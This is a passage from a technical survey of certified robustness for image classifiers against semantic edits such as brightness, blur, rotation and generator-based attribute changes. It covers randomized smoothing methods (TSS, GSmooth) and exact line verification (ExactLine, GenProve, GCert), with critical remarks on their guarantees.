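The true vote shares are unknown, so the verifier estimates them from $n$ copies. It replaces $p_A$ with a lower confidence bound and $p_B$ with an upper one, as in the formula given in *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security. If 99% of 100,000 copies vote for $A$, using these bounds at 99.9% confidence reduces the range in the example only from 0.47 to 0.46.

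The number of copies matters more when the vote is unanimous. If all $n$ copies vote for $A$, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma=0.2$, a unanimous vote certifies a range of 0.30 with 100 copies, 0.64 with 10,000 and 0.76 with 100,000. A vote of 100,000 copies can certify at most about $3.8\,\sigma$, however stable the classifier is.

For brightness, the derivation also assumes that brightening by $b$ and then by $\beta$ equals one brightening by $b+\beta$, which is false once pixel values reach the limit. For example, a pixel of 0.8 brightened by 0.3 stops at 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7. Li and colleagues note that their system TSS, which certifies brightness in this way, leaves out this clipping, whereas Semantify-NN includes it. The TSS guarantee therefore covers images with values above 1, which an ordinary image file cannot store, but does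 not strictly cover a photograph whose sky has turned pure white. The two versions of the edit agree when no pixel reaches the limit.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, not to the base classifier $f$. At $p_A=0.99$, $f$ may misclassify one in a hundred random brightenings, and an attacker can choose one of those. Certifying the vote and then running the network only once to save time therefore gives no guarantee.

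### Edits that combine

The brightness argument works because two brightenings amount to one. Li and colleagues call an edit $\phi$ resolvable if a second application can always be merged with the first:

$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta)=\phi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta)).$$

The function $\gamma_\alpha$ computes the combined setting. It must be smooth and give different results for different values of $\beta$. For any edit with such a function, an attack with setting $\alpha$ only changes the distribution of the random settings, so adding noise to the setting is enough to prove robustness.

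In the simplest cases the settings add up. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and if $\alpha$ is the square of the blur's width, blurring by $\alpha$ and then by $\beta$ equals blurring by $\alpha+\beta$. Nobody can blur by a negative amount, so TSS draws the blur from an exponential distribution, which has only positive values. With mean $m$, the certified range is

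$$R=m\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p_A+p_B}.$$

For $m=10$ and the vote shares used above, this gives 39, while the normal formula with the same spread gives 23. Li and colleagues compared three distributions with equal variance, and the exponential had the highest average certified range on all three datasets they tested.

Contrast combined with brightness is harder. TSS writes the edit as $e^k(x+b)$, so two edits in a row give

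$$e^{k_2}\big(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\big)=e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\big).$$

The attacker's contrast setting and the random one add up, but the attacker's setting also rescales the random brightness shift that follows. If the attacker halves the contrast, that shift counts double. TSS first calculates how far this rescaling could lower the vote for $A$, then applies a two-dimensional version of the range formula to the lowered vote.

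Li and colleagues also treat translation as additive if reflection padding fills the empty strip. Strictly, translation is additive only if the pixels pushed off one edge return at the other. With reflection padding, shifting an image ten pixels right and then ten pixels left does not restore the strip that was lost.

### Rotating twice by 15 degrees

Rotating a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and blurs the picture. Rotation is therefore not resolvable, and neither is scaling.

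Fischer and colleagues keep the noise on the angle and add a second layer of smoothing to absorb the difference. Write $T_\beta$ for a rotation with interpolation. The error is

$$\epsilon=T_\beta(T_\gamma(x))-T_{\beta+\gamma}(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is the attacker's angle and $\beta$ the random one. They look for a number $E$ that exceeds the length of $\epsilon$ for nearly all random angles. Each rotated copy then goes to a classifier that is itself smoothed with pixel noise and certified within distance $E$, so the small difference cannot change its answer. If $E$ fails with probability $\rho$, they subtract $\rho$ from $p_A$ and add it to $p_B$. With $\rho=0.005$, the range falls from $2.33\,\sigma$ to $2.17\,\sigma$ in the running example.

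Their paper also distinguishes between certifying a clean picture and certifying one that may already have been edited, which other work on geometric edits tends not to do. With brightness, someone who has only the edited photograph can still certify it. If the certified range is larger than any change the attacker was allowed to make, it includes the original, so the classifier must give the original the same answer. This fails with rotation, because turning the received picture back does not recover the original. A certificate computed from clean test pictures shows how often the classifier is robust, but it does not help someone who receives a picture that may already have been rotated.

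To give that person a guarantee, Fischer and colleagues compute a range of values for each pixel that covers every original that could have produced the received picture. They then derive $E$ from those ranges. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation and that tight bounds are hard to get. They report certified robustness to rotations of up to 30° for half the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

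TSS puts no noise on the angle. For rotation and scaling it smooths with ordinary pixel noise, which gives each picture a certified ball, and it lines up enough balls to cover every rotated version of the photograph:

1. Choose $N$ evenly spaced angles $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$ in the range and rotate the photograph by each.
2. Take a vote over noisy copies of each rotated picture. If all $N$ votes give the correct class, let $R$ be the smallest of the $N$ certified radii.
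3. Find an upper bound on how far any rotated picture can be from the nearest of the $N$ pictures:

$$M=\max_{\alpha}\,\min_{i}\,\|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2 .$$

4. If the bound on $M$ is below $R$, every angle in the range gets the same answer.

The third step turns this dense test into a proof. TSS compares the pictures at a second, finer set of angles between the first ones. From the contrast between neighbouring pixels and their distance from the centre, it also computes a constant $L$ that limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. Between two fine angles a step $h$ apart, the squared distance cannot exceed the average of its values at the two ends by more than $Lh/2$. TSS uses a larger margin of $Lh$, so its bound still holds.

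The fine angles need only image arithmetic, not runs of the classifier. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 556 coarse angles and 200 fine angles per gap, computing the bound took under two seconds. A single ball certified with pixel noise is far too small to cover a useful edit, but a chain of such balls can cover a rotation of 60 degrees.

TSS also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture. Otherwise, pixels would enter and leave at the corners and the distance would jump. The certified set therefore contains round pictures with about 79% of the original area.

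### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

TSS certified full-size ImageNet networks, which DeepG and its successors did not. Its tests used 500 photographs and a 99.9% confidence level. An undefended network classified 74.4% of the photographs correctly before any attack. In the table, "certified" counts only photographs that were classified correctly and whose classification was certified, and the attack results are for the strongest of several random and adaptive searches.

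| Edit and range | Certified | TSS under attack | TSS, no attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 18.4% |
| Contrast ±40%, brightness ±0.4 | 61.4% | 68.4% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 72.6% | 46.2% |
| Blur up to 10, shift up to 10 pixels, contrast and brightness ±20% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 61.6% | 4.0% |
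| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 46.2% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±0.2 | 26.8% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 21.2% |

For brightness, certified accuracy is only 0.4 points, or two photographs, below accuracy under attack, so the method leaves almost nothing undecided. The smoothed classifier is also hardly less accurate than the undefended one on unedited photographs. With $\sigma=0.4$, certifying a brightness range of 0.4 requires only 84% of the votes.

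The large gap for translation comes partly from the number of samples. TSS used noise with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, so certifying a shift of 100 pixels takes 99.96% of the votes. With a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the certified accuracy was inevitably 0.0%, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies only 76 pixels. Only about 31,000 whole-pixel shifts lie within a distance of 100 pixels, so testing them all would take about a third as many runs of the network and involve no sampling error.

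The results for TSS are much weaker on rotation and scaling. Under attack, the undefended network did better than TSS by 13 points on scaling and about as well on rotation. A user who adopts TSS against scaling gets a proof for about a quarter of the pictures but more errors on the rest. But when the attacker can also adjust the brightness, the undefended network falls to 21.2% on rotated pictures, while TSS hardly changes.

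### Training and computing time

Voting helps only if the base classifier is usually right on the random copies, which ordinary networks are not. Hedayatnia and colleagues say this is why smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly. The standard remedy is to train the base classifier on noisy pictures. TSS trains on randomly edited pictures, with the edits mostly drawn from the distribution it later uses for the vote, and adds a training term that rewards consistent answers across copies of the same picture.

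Training cannot remove the cost of the noise itself. A randomly brightened photograph is still easy to recognise, but the rotation certificates add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel, half the range from black to white. The choice of noise level is a compromise, as the results for rotations of up to 30° show:

| Pixel noise | Correct without attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
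| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

With too little noise, the certified balls are too small to cover the gaps between angles. Adding noise enlarges the balls for a given vote share, but it also obscures the image, so the classifier loses votes it needs.

The training also helped against edits that TSS does not certify. On CIFAR-10 images severely corrupted by fog, snow, frost and other effects, a TSS model trained on blur, translation, contrast and brightness classified 67.4% correctly, compared with 53.9% for an undefended network. On the corrupted ImageNet images, it classified 21.9% correctly, compared with 18.3% for the undefended network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method without certificates.

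Certifying one ImageNet photograph on Li and colleagues' graphics card took 45 seconds for brightness and 39 minutes for rotation. At that rate, certifying rotation for all 500 test photographs would take almost two weeks. TSS would take far longer if it did not stop each vote as soon as the result is clear enough. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* puts the usual requirement at tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input and notes that few papers have tried to reduce it. One of those papers searches for a smaller number of samples that keeps the loss of radius within a chosen limit.

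Certification can happen once, in advance, on a test set, but the deployed system has to take the vote for every picture it classifies. The vote can use fewer copies if no certified range is needed for that picture, but it always requires more than one run of the network.

### A network in place of the formula

TSS needs a new derivation for each kind of edit, and for some edits, such as zoom blur or pixelation, nobody has a convenient one. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the edit instead. Their stand-in network has a fixed form:

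$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big).$$

$F_2$ encodes the image, $F_1$ encodes the setting $\theta$, and $H$ turns the sum of the two codes into the edited image. In practice $F_1$ is linear, with matrix $A_1$, so raising the setting moves the code in a fixed direction. If encoding the edited image with $F_2$ gave the original image's code shifted in that same direction, a second edit would combine with the first into a single edit, and the brightness argument would apply.

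Real edits do not behave so neatly, so GSmooth adds a second kind of noise, with as many entries as the picture has pixel values, to the code itself. With $\sigma_1$ for the noise on the setting and $\sigma_2$ for the noise on the code, the certified range is

$$R=\frac{1}{2M^*}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),\qquad M^*=\max_{\xi}\sqrt{\frac1{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{d(\xi)^2}{\sigma_2^2}}.$$

Here $d(\xi)$ is the norm of the difference between $A_1$ and the rate at which the code of the edited photograph changes at setting $\xi$, so it measures how far the edit is from being resolvable. If $d(\xi)$ is zero, $M^*=1/\sigma_1$ and the familiar formula applies. If $d(\xi)$ is 1 and both noise levels are 0.2, the range in the running example shrinks from 0.47 to 0.33. More noise on the code lowers $M^*$ but also makes the decoded pictures harder to classify.

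Hao and colleagues were the first to report certified accuracy above zero for several of these edits. On CIFAR-10, their method, GSmooth, certified 39.7% of pictures for rotational blur, 25.0% for defocus blur, 44.6% for zoom blur and 45.3% for pixelation. For rotation and scaling, its certified accuracy was about five points lower than that of TSS, which has a dedicated bound for those edits. They ran no ImageNet tests and reported no results for snow, the example in their introduction.

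The theorem applies to the stand-in network, but the attacker will use the real edit. Hao and colleagues prove that if the stand-in's picture never differs from the real edit's by more than a small $\varepsilon$, the range for the real edit exceeds $R(1-A\varepsilon)$, where $A$ depends on the stand-in network and not on the classifier. This condition is hard to meet, because training reduces the average error on randomly generated examples, and the average can be low even if the error is large at the setting an attacker would choose. Hao and colleagues say that their results include the correction, but they give no values for $\varepsilon$ or $A$.

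The maximum in $M^*$ has a similar problem because GSmooth finds it by numerical search. If the search misses the peak, $M^*$ is too small and the certified range is too large. For defocus blur, certified accuracy is 25.0% and accuracy under an adaptive attack is 25.5%, which is reassuring in practice, but an attack cannot show that an assumption holds everywhere. GSmooth is best read as a proof that depends on two numerically checked conditions.

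### Several edits at once

TSS requires more derivations when edits are combined. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov et al., 2023) replaces these derivations with one numerical procedure that applies to any combination of resolvable edits. The procedure bounds how fast the vote can change as the attacker moves the settings $\beta$ away from their values for the unedited picture. The bound is a product $p(q)\,g(\beta)$, where $q$ is the current vote share and $g$ depends only on the settings.

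Suppose the correct class starts with a share $h$ above one half. The other classes together have $1-h$, and the attack cannot succeed before they reach one half. The vote is therefore safe along a path of edits as long as

$$\int_{\text{path}} g(\beta)\,dt\;<\;\int_{1-h}^{1/2}\frac{dq}{p(q)} .$$

The left side adds up the shift the edit can cause, and the right side is the largest shift the vote can withstand without changing. For brightness alone, the left side is $b$ and the right side is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(h)$, so the condition is the earlier formula with $p_B=1-p_A$. For other edits, the program estimates both factors. It draws many random settings, works out which of them the attack would make more frequent, and assumes that the base classifier fails on exactly those.

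One check at the end of a path covers everything along it, and the certified region need not be symmetric. That suits an edit like gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power. However, the guarantee is again somewhat weaker than the theorem behind it, because the program estimates its bounds from random samples and interpolates them over a grid, while the stated confidence covers only the vote count. With two or more settings, there are also infinitely many paths to check.

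On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 69% of images for brightness shifts of up to 0.4, compared with 68% for TSS, and both methods reached 59% for blur. They report a much larger lead for translations of up to 56 pixels in each direction, 49% compared with 28%. The new bound can hardly explain this lead, because translations are additive and the two methods use the same formula for additive edits with normal noise. The difference more likely comes from the networks or the noise levels.

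Some newer work still classifies by vote but changes how the copies differ from one another. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) classifies radar images by voting over synthesized views of the same object. In the paper's tests, this protected better than pixel noise for the same number of classifier runs and also improved accuracy on unattacked images. The protection results are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies, and producing each view takes more computation than adding noise.

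*Interpretable but Fragile?* instead flips human-readable concepts at random and certifies how many flips the vote can tolerate without changing its result. Flipping concepts more often could lower the accuracy but raise the average certified number, because the average includes only pictures that the vote got right, and the difficult ones drop out as the noise grows.

### Random edits and chosen edits

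*CC-Cert* (2021) bounds the probability that a classifier fails when the edit is drawn at random from a stated distribution. A bound of 0.1% means that up to one in a thousand such edits may fool the model. A smoothing certificate instead covers any setting in the range that an attacker might pick, and its 0.1% chance of error comes only from the defender's random sampling.

That guarantee is meaningful against weather or a shaky camera, whose effects aren't chosen to fool the network, but it can be worth very little against an attacker. Suppose a network misreads a photograph only when its angle falls within a strip 0.06° wide in a 60° range. A random rotation from that range fools it one time in a thousand, but an attacker who tries the range in steps of 0.05° always succeeds within about 1,200 tries. Engstrom and colleagues found that, for most images, only a few of the angles in their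 rotation grid fooled the classifier, so such narrow strips are probably common.

Li and colleagues changed the contrast and brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 40% and gave them to an undefended network with 88.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.0% when the attacker kept the worst of ten random edits, to 21.0% with the worst of a hundred, and to 9.6% with an adaptive search.

Guarantees against random perturbations are easier to obtain than worst-case guarantees, which makes them tempting to report. *PROVEN* (2018) considers pixel noise with a known distribution and certified up to about 75% more than the worst-case verifier CROWN, with 99.99% confidence instead of certainty. Most of that gain comes from considering random noise instead of the worst case.

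The same difference can be easy to miss when methods are compared. For rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet, Li and colleagues list 16% for the method of Fischer and colleagues and 30.4% for TSS, but they note that the first figure holds only for randomly drawn rotations, while the second holds for any rotation in the range.

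## Certifying one attribute direction of an image generator

GSmooth replaces the edit's formula with a neural network, but its guarantee depends on two conditions that are checked numerically. When a learned edit has a single setting, a verifier can do better by tracking every edited image exactly. As in Semantify-NN, the verifier places the edit before the classifier and analyses the two as one network, but here the edit is an image generator.

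Let $z$ be the code from which the generator $G$ reproduces a photograph, and let $v$ be a direction in latent space that adds glasses. The edited pictures are $G(z+tv)$, with the strength $t$ running from 0 to some limit $T$. If $f_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct class and $f_{y'}$ its score for a wrong one, the correct class leads by

$$m(t)=f_y\big(G(z+tv)\big)-f_{y'}\big(G(z+tv)\big),\qquad 0\le t\le T .$$

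A certificate proves that the correct class scores higher than every wrong class for every $t$ in the range. The joined network may have a hundred thousand neurons, but its only input is $t$, so the codes form a straight line segment.

### How a network bends a line

Take a generator that draws pictures of two pixels, $p_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ and $p_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2t-1)$, and a classifier whose correct class leads by

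$$y=p_1-p_2+0.1=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2t-1)+0.1 .$$

As $t$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the first pixel brightens and the second stays black, so the picture moves in a straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,0)$. After that, the second pixel also brightens, twice as fast as the first, and the picture moves in a straight line to $(1,1)$. The generator therefore maps one line segment of codes to two connected line segments of pictures, with a corner at $t=0.5$.

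The lead changes at a constant rate along each segment, so its lowest value must be at an end or a corner. The lead at these three points is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so it never drops below 0.1.

Bounding each pixel with a separate interval cannot prove this. Each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, so the guaranteed lead is only $0-1+0.1=-0.9$. The lead has that value at the picture $(0,1)$, which this generator never produces.

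The linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly would succeed here, because the line above the second ReLU gives $p_2\le t$ and therefore $y\ge0.1$. They have difficulty with a realistic generator because, like all convex methods, they must also cover every blend of its pictures. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) illustrates this with a head that turns from one side to the other, where the average of the two end pictures shows two half-transparent faces overlaid. Following the chain avoids these blends because it splits the range of $t$ exactly where the network bends.

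### ExactLine

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, turned the idea into an algorithm called ExactLine. It works on networks whose layers are all piecewise linear, which includes convolutions, ReLU, max pooling and batch normalization. For a network of linear and ReLU layers, it proceeds as follows:

1. At a linear layer, compute the new positions of the segment's two ends. Everything between them stays on a straight line.
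2. At a ReLU layer, find where the segment bends. If it runs from $Q$ to $R$, its $i$-th entry passes through zero at the fraction

$$\alpha_i=\frac{-Q_i}{R_i-Q_i}$$

of the way along. Cut the segment at every $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, then apply ReLU to the cut points.

3. Pass each piece to the next layer and repeat.

Because a linear map preserves ratios along a line, the algorithm can translate every cut back into a position on the original segment.

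Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the steps with a made-up loan network that takes a person's age and income and outputs an approval score and a premium. Someone aged 20 earns $30,000 and expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady growth in between. Before the ReLU, the two outputs run from $(-1,4)$ to $(2,-2)$. The score crosses zero a third of the way along and the premium two thirds of the way along, which divides the line into three pieces. After the ReLU, the score is zero until the person is 23 years and four months old, and the premium is zero from 26 years and eight months. The method finds both ages exactly, without sampling the ten years.

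They also applied ExactLine to ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. As they varied the distance to the other aircraft, the network's advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left" and back to "weak left". A plot made from sampled distances had missed the "strong left" interval.

Each cut adds a piece, and the next layer may cut each piece again. With $l$ ReLU layers of $d$ neurons, the number of pieces can grow in proportion to $d^l$, or roughly ten billion for five layers of 100 neurons. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that, in practice, most neurons keep the same sign along the whole line and cause no cuts. ExactLine often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Restricting the codes to a line keeps this manageable, because a two-dimensional sheet of codes would break into polygons, which are harder to store and cut.

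The method also restricts the generator's design. Many image generators end with a smooth function such as tanh, which keeps pixel values in range but turns a straight segment into a curve. Using ExactLine requires replacing that function with a piecewise-linear one or bounding it.

### GenProve and the share of a segment

Generators are harder for ExactLine than classifiers, because a good generator produces many different pictures along a line and so bends the line in more places. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev therefore gave up some exactness in their verifier, which they called ApproxLine in 2020. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues published it as GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021).

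GenProve follows the chain of segments as ExactLine does, but when a chain has more than 1,000 points, it replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes. A box keeps only an interval for each neuron, but it usually loses little precision because it covers a small part of the chain. GenProve would give ExactLine's answer if it never used boxes, and would be ordinary interval propagation if it boxed the whole segment at the start.

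The verifier can also report what share of the segment keeps its label when some of it doesn't. Each piece has a weight equal to its share of the original segment, and a box's weight is the sum of the weights of the pieces it replaces. Mirman and colleagues give an example with a chain through the points $(1,2)$, $(-1,3)$, $(-1,3.5)$, $(1,4.5)$ and $(3.5,2)$, whose four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. ReLU sets negative first entries to zero, which splits the first and third segments in two, making six in total. The verifier replaces the first five, which lie close together, with one box of weight 0.6. After the last layer, the whole box lies on the side of the correct class, but part of the remaining segment does not, so at least 60% of the original segment keeps its label.

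That 60% counts the last segment as a complete failure. GenProve can do better, because it knows exactly where a segment crosses the boundary between two classes and can count the part on the correct side. Only the boxes leave any doubt. If $e$ is the weight of all the correct parts of segments and $\lambda_j$ the weight of box $j$, the share $s$ satisfies

$$e+\sum_{j\ \text{entirely correct}}\lambda_j\;\le\; s\;\le\; e+\sum_{j\ \text{at least partly correct}}\lambda_j .$$

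Both limits hold with certainty, but a share below 100% does not protect against an attacker, just as a guarantee for random edits does not. An upper limit below 100% proves that some setting changes the label.

### Celebrity faces and 40 attributes

Mirman and colleagues tested the verifier on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA faces. A decoder with 74,128 neurons generated the faces, and a detector with 24,676 neurons predicted which of 40 attributes each face had. They used 100 pairs of photographs. The two photographs in each pair showed the same celebrity and had the same attribute labels. For each pair, they computed how much of the line between the two photographs' codes produced faces that kept those attributes.

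The verifier's upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and it ran in under 30 seconds. Exact propagation often ran out of memory on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes, and HZono, a fast convex method, proved nothing. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, exact propagation fit into memory and gave perfect answers, but it took more than twice as long as the verifier. Two convex methods that are more precise than HZono also proved nothing in that experiment.

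Random sampling also did badly, though the comparison demanded high precision. Mirman and colleagues sampled until the statistical bounds were 0.002 apart at 99.99% confidence, and many runs hit the 60-second time limit. For a share near 90%, that precision takes about 1.4 million pictures. Bounds 0.02 apart may be precise enough for many purposes and would take about 14,000.

In another experiment, Mirman and colleagues encoded a photograph and its mirror image and followed the line between the two codes, along which the head appears to turn. None of the 40 attributes describes which way the head faces, so the detector's output should not change. They could prove this for 32 of the 40 attributes, even in the worst case. The upper and lower limits on the shares were at most three millionths apart.

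They also tested adding a moustache to the face in one photograph. The direction $m$ was the average code of faces with a moustache minus the average code of faces without one, and the segment ran from the photograph's code to that code plus $2m$. For 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", the detector's answer provably stayed the same along the whole segment. For "no beard", it stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

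That result is remarkably precise, but it depends on the length of the segment. If the detector's answer changes only once, it changes at about $1.67\,m$, so the same detector would have scored 100% if the segment had stopped at $m$. A reported share should therefore come with the endpoint, and preferably a picture of it, so that readers can judge whether the moustache is reasonable or exaggerated.

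It is also unclear whether the decoder or the detector is responsible for the remaining 16.5%. Some viewers would say that a face with a heavy moustache no longer counts as "no beard". The decoder might also add stubble to the chin, in which case the detector would be right to change its output. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that testing either the generator or the classifier requires trusting the other. If neither is trusted, the proof only measures how consistent the two are.

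### Dropping the photograph, or the generator

Some related methods define the set of codes differently. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) verifies perception networks that output a number instead of a class against all the images that a generator produces from an interval of codes. The result therefore covers a range of scenes rather than the neighborhood of one photograph. The paper calls this global correctness, but it covers only scenes that the generator can produce.

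*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) leaves the generator out of the proof. The classifier and the generator share an encoder $e$, which turns a photograph $x$ into a code $e(x)$. The verifier changes selected entries of that code by up to $\epsilon$ and checks only the layers that turn codes into class scores, so it doesn't have to follow pixels through a decoder. However, applying the proof to real edits requires an extra assumption. If $x'$ is a photograph of the same person with glasses, the proof applies to $x'$ only if $e(x')$ lies within the permitted changes to $e(x)$, and adding glasses may well change other entries too.

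### GCert: directions from the generator's Jacobian

A moustache direction is easy to find if thousands of photographs are labelled "moustache". In GCert, Yuan and colleagues look for directions without such labels, then pass a segment along the direction to an existing verifier. ExactLine gives an exact answer, and GenProve bounds the share of the segment on which the classifier's prediction stays the same. AI2, an earlier verifier, is incomplete, so it may fail to certify a segment that is in fact robust.

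To find the directions, GCert computes the generator's Jacobian $J$ at the photograph's code. This is a table of slopes, in which each entry gives the rate at which one pixel changes with one entry of the code. A small step $\delta$ in direction $v$ changes the picture by

$$G(z+\delta v)-G(z)\approx\delta\,Jv .$$

A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly they change the picture. Each direction becomes a candidate edit.

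For an edit to one part of the face, such as the eyes, GCert splits the picture into a foreground and a background. The code that Yuan and colleagues released as *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* (2023) marks the eyes of a 256 by 256 face with a rectangle 20 pixels high and 115 wide. If $J_B$ contains the slopes of the background pixels, the method takes a direction that changes the eyes and removes whatever part of it would change the background, so that

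$$J_B\,v\approx 0 .$$

For rotation and other geometric edits, GCert adds edited copies of the pictures to the generator's training data. For artistic styles and weather, it trains the generator to translate between ordinary and filtered pictures. The fog, for example, comes from an image-processing library, so the generator learns to imitate simulated fog.

The choice of directions serves the requirement of independence. For continuity, the other requirement, Yuan and colleagues add a term to the generator's training loss. The term picks two random codes $z_1$ and $z_2$ and a point $z_\gamma$ a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from the first to the second. In both the paper and the code, it is the average over all pixels of

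$$\big(\gamma\,G(z_2)-G(z_\gamma)-(1-\gamma)\,G(z_1)\big)^2 .$$

The second minus sign looks like a mistake. If the picture moves along a straight path, then $G(z_\gamma)=(1-\gamma)G(z_1)+\gamma G(z_2)$, and the term should be zero. As printed, it leaves $-2(1-\gamma)G(z_1)$ inside the brackets, so it penalizes even a straight path. The penalty would vanish entirely only for a generator that always outputs zeros.

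With a plus sign, the term would have another problem, because it would be zero only if the halfway picture were the average of the two end pictures. Training on it would push the generator towards the double exposures that Mirman and colleagues wanted to keep out of the certified set. The rest of the training objective would counteract this, because a half-transparent face doesn't look like a photograph. Continuity alone cannot ensure that a path contains the right edits. A cross-fade from an upright digit to a rotated one is continuous, but none of its intermediate pictures is a rotation of the digit.

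In their slides, Yuan and colleagues advise that GCert can learn to cover rotations of up to 30° if training pictures rotated by 30° are added, because continuity covers the angles in between. Confirming this requires checking the intermediate pictures.

### "60% tighter"

Yuan and colleagues compared GCert with DeepG, which computes lower and upper linear bounds for every pixel of a rotated image. For rotation, the pixel bounds were 0.075 wide with GCert and 0.120 wide with DeepG. GCert's bounds are "60% tighter" in the sense that DeepG's are 60% wider ($0.120/0.075=1.6$). Measured from DeepG's width, GCert's are 37.5% narrower ($(0.120-0.075)/0.120=0.375$).

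Narrower bounds are better only if they still contain the real rotations. DeepG proves that its bounds do. GCert's bounds apply to the images its generator produces, and a generator that blurs edges or rotates the object slightly too little would also produce a narrower range. Rotating the test images through many angles and recording each pixel's actual range would show how much of the difference is real precision.

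Yuan and colleagues used ExactLine to certify geometric edits on MNIST. Convolutional networks were more robust than fully connected ones, deeper networks were more robust than shallow ones, and training on edited pictures also improved robustness. These differences are plausible and are probably better evidence about the classifiers than the absolute rates are, because every classifier was tested on pictures from the generator.

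For faces, they used GenProve to test a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Between 60.3% and 69.7% of the edits to the eyes left its answer unchanged, compared with 95.0% to 98.1% of the edits to the hair. These ranges are much wider than the gaps that Mirman and colleagues reported, but they don't overlap, so edits to the eyes change the network's answer more often than edits to the hair.

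At least 30.3% of the eye edits changed the network's answer, but some of those changes may have been correct. People recognize each other partly by their eyes, so an edit that reshapes them may produce someone else's face. Yuan and colleagues remark that local edits "may mutate key attributes". Changing the hair leaves the person the same, so the failures on hair are more likely to be errors.

A driving network had certified rates of 70.9% under heavy rain and 61.7% under heavy fog. The fog figure depends partly on whether the road is still visible in the heaviest fog in the range. Of the edits they compared, Yuan and colleagues found that artistic styles and weather filters changed a network's answers more than geometric edits did. They link this to the known tendency of image networks to rely on texture.

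### Sound and complete for which pictures?

Yuan and colleagues claim that GCert makes sound and complete certification possible for edits that earlier methods could cover only loosely or not at all. They argue that continuity and independence together make the segment between two codes correspond to exactly the edited pictures between its two ends. An exact verifier such as ExactLine can then determine whether the network is robust to those edits.

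The user cares about a set $P$ of edited pictures, such as all rotations of a photograph by up to 30°, while the generator draws a set $P_G$ along the segment. ExactLine is sound and complete for $P_G$, apart from rounding errors. Its proof is sound for $P$ only if $P_G$ contains every picture in $P$. It is complete for $P$ only if $P_G$ contains nothing else, because a classifier that is correct on every real rotation could be denied a certificate for misclassifying one extra picture. ExactLine is therefore guaranteed to be both sound and complete for $P$ only if the two sets are identical.

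A ReLU generator can hardly reproduce rotation exactly. It moves the picture along a chain of straight segments, but under real rotation, pixel values depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, and for almost any photograph they trace a curve. The chain can stay close to the curve but can't coincide with it. A certificate could still be sound if it allowed for the difference by covering a small ball around each generated picture, but GCert's claim includes no such margin.

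The evidence that the sets are even close is also limited. Yuan and colleagues checked continuity only on sampled pictures and only for geometric edits. Their code fits the smallest enclosing rectangle around an object and measures its geometry, which is a sensible test for rotation or scaling but can't measure a smile or a hairstyle. The edits that most need a generator have therefore been checked the least.

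The direction's independence weakens with distance from the photograph's own code. GCert computes $J_B v\approx0$ at that code and then follows $v$ for a whole step, which is 1 in the repository's example. If a background pixel changes by $\max(0,t-0.2)$ along the direction, its slope at $t=0$ is zero, so the method treats it as unaffected, but by $t=1$ it has changed by 0.8. In a ReLU generator, the slopes stay constant only until the first bend in the segment, and after that the eye direction may also begin to alter the hair.

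ExactLine could measure this drift with little extra computation. Each background pixel changes at a constant rate along each piece, so its largest change must occur at an end of the segment or where two pieces meet. The verifier already computes the images at those points. A user could then shorten the segment until the background stays within an agreed limit. This check would not show whether the eyes still belong to the same person.

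Perpendicular directions do not necessarily correspond to separate attributes either, because coupled attributes such as wrinkles and grey hair can share one direction. The decomposition numbers the directions but does not name them, so a person has to look at the pictures and decide which direction means "smile" or "age". If the name is wrong, the certificate is still valid, but for a different edit than the one named.

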